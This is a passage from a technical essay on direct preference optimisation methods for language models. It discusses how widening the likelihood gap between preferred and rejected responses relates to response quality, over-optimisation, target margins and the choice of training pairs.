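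In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined larger models, the 7B and 35B versions of Cohere's Command R. They tried six settings each for DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and used a reward model to compare the resulting responses with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models. Very large gaps went with worse responses, especially under DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. Shi and colleagues averaged log-likelihoods per token, so response length can't directly account for this result.

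They suggest two warning signs that developers can monitor during training. One is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which means their probabilities are becoming less even. The other is a fall in the ten tokens' total probability, which makes odd word choices more common.

### When a wider gap must help

There is one case in which a wider gap guarantees a better model. Draw two independent responses from the model as it currently stands, and let the pair's gap run from the response with the higher true reward to the other. For a small training step,

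change in average reward = ½ × average of (reward difference × change in gap)

This follows because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. For example, suppose a model gives a good answer, with a reward of 1, 40% of the time, and a bad answer, with a reward of 0, the rest of the time. Two samples from the model differ 48% of the time. If a training step widens the gap between the two answers by 0.1 nats, the average reward rises by ½ × 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.024, and the good answer's probability rises to 42.4%.

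The equation requires fresh pairs from the current model. If the reference model generated the dataset, the stored pairs meet this condition at the start of training, but less and less as the model moves away from the reference. This would explain why the gap tracks quality early in training but not later. If other models generated the responses, the gap on the stored pairs may be a poor guide to quality from the start.

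Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible responses. The dataset compares only the first two, and judges prefer each of them half the time. If the reference model gives these two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. The trained model could give each of them 50%, or it could give each 0.05% and the third response 99.9%. The gap is 0 in both cases, but the second model almost always writes the third response, which no judge has seen. Pan and colleagues make the related point that the DPO loss gives no direct signal to favour good responses that are missing from the dataset.

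### Stopping the gap from widening

For a pair that always gets the same label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum. Most datasets contain only one label per pair. The loss over the whole dataset also has no finite minimum if the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives every training pair a positive margin. At β = 0.1, the gap must widen by 46 nats to bring a pair's loss down to 0.01, and by another 23 for each further tenfold reduction. According to Yang and colleagues, Fisch and others showed in 2024 that the implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often with almost no probability left on the preferred responses.

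SLiC sets a finite target, as IPO does. In the versions that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used, the target margin is 1, which means widening the gap by 10 nats at β = 0.1. The SLiC loss is flat beyond the target, whereas IPO's loss pulls the gap back. SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO did, while IPO was less prone to it and stayed closer to the reference model. A loss that stops pushing the gap wider once a training pair reaches the target was evidently not enough to reduce over-optimisation, but IPO's pull back towards the target may have helped.

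A finite target doesn't ensure the correct order. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference gap is negative and larger in size than the target widening, the order is still wrong when the IPO loss reaches zero. For example, with a reference gap of −20 nats and a target widening of 10 nats, the loss reaches zero at a gap of −10 nats.

Other methods put the target inside the logistic loss. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write the general form as

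−log σ( r_w − r_l − γ )

where r_w and r_l are the two responses' rewards and γ, unrelated to the γ above, is the target. This loss continues to fall past the target, so it doesn't stop the widening. It actually asks for more. With DPO's implicit rewards, β = 0.1 and γ = 1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5 and keeps at least half its full weight until the gap has widened by 10 nats.

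SimPO, a 2024 method that uses this form, also drops the reference model and changes the reward to β times the average log-likelihood per token. Every pair then has the same positive target for its per-token gap, which deals with both response length and a reference model that ranks the responses wrongly. Yang and colleagues describe ordinary DPO as using the reference model's gap as the target, which can therefore be negative. Their method adds a constraint to keep the target from going below zero.

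Limiting the gap, as IPO does, doesn't consistently improve the responses. In the comparison by Sun, Wu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 46.8% after DPO and 38.3% after IPO. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 22.5% after DPO and 24.0% after IPO, a difference that could easily be noise.

### Which gaps are worth widening

In the equation for fresh pairs, widening a gap helps in proportion to the difference in reward. Recent experiments using ratings in place of true rewards are consistent with this. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in rating between the two responses and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Llama-3-8B improved most with the largest differences and least with the smallest. Large differences also led to larger DPO margins, so wider separation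 accompanied better responses in this experiment.

The pairs with small rating differences were still useful for imitation. Pang, Zhu and colleagues ran DPO on most of the dataset, then SFT on the preferred responses from 7,387 pairs whose ratings differed by less than 0.5. This worked better than discarding those pairs or running DPO on the whole dataset. When two responses are almost equally good, a model can learn little from the difference between them, but both may be worth copying. The SFT stage also counteracted DPO's tendency to produce long responses, which may explain some of the improvement in length-adjusted scores.

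Discarding pairs with closer ratings can save a lot of training data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports tests of five minimum rating differences in repeated rounds of contrastive training. Raising the minimum from 1 to 5 cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at a minimum of 3. Stricter selection may have made each pair more informative, but it also shrank the dataset, so the test can't separate the two effects.

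A developer can also give each pair its own target instead of discarding pairs. Sun, Wu and colleagues raise the target when the model's current margin is large and lower it when the margin is small, because they assume that small margins indicate ambiguous labels. Adding this to SimPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.1% to 39.0%. The method identifies ambiguity from the model's own margins, so it could also lower the target for a clear preference that the model hasn't learned yet.

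*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) obtains the targets from judges, who decide which of two response pairs shows the stronger preference. The margin on the weaker pair becomes the target for the stronger one. If the weaker pair has a margin of 1.5 and the stronger one has 2, the loss subtracts 1.5 from 2 and treats the stronger pair as having a margin of 0.5.

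They built these comparisons for Llama-3.2-3B in two ways. One used every pair equally often as the stronger preference, and the other drew pairs at random, which gave strong preferences more influence. Equal use raised reward accuracy by about 8 percentage points over the nearest baseline, mostly by correcting weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. Random selection gave lower accuracy but better responses from the model. Reward accuracy is therefore misleading if it counts a trivial preference as much as an important one.

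### Does the wider gap cause the improvement?

DPO usually produces both a wider gap and better scores than Pref-FT. Both results come from the same change of loss, so their appearing together doesn't show that the wider gap causes the better scores. DPO may also move the model further from the reference model and make its responses longer, and either change could affect the scores. Later in DPO training, the gap can widen while quality falls, so widening the gap doesn't always improve the model. The early widening may still be responsible for the early gains.

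Researchers could test this with an experiment based on the equation for fresh pairs. At several points during a Pref-FT run and a DPO run, they could sample new pairs from the current model, score them with an independent judge, and measure how the next few training steps change each pair's gap. If DPO also widens the gaps on these fresh pairs more than Pref-FT does, and mostly on pairs with large differences in quality, that would account for its higher scores. If the extra widening appears only on stored pairs, it is at most a by-product of whatever makes DPO better.

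The matched comparisons suggested earlier, at equal KL divergence and response length, would rule out two other explanations. Researchers could also add a penalty to DPO that holds the gap on held-out pairs at Pref-FT's level. If the penalty removed most of DPO's advantage at matched KL divergence and length, the wider gap would be a likely cause. DPO on randomly assigned labels would be a useful control, because it can widen the gap on training pairs through memorisation without teaching the model anything about quality.
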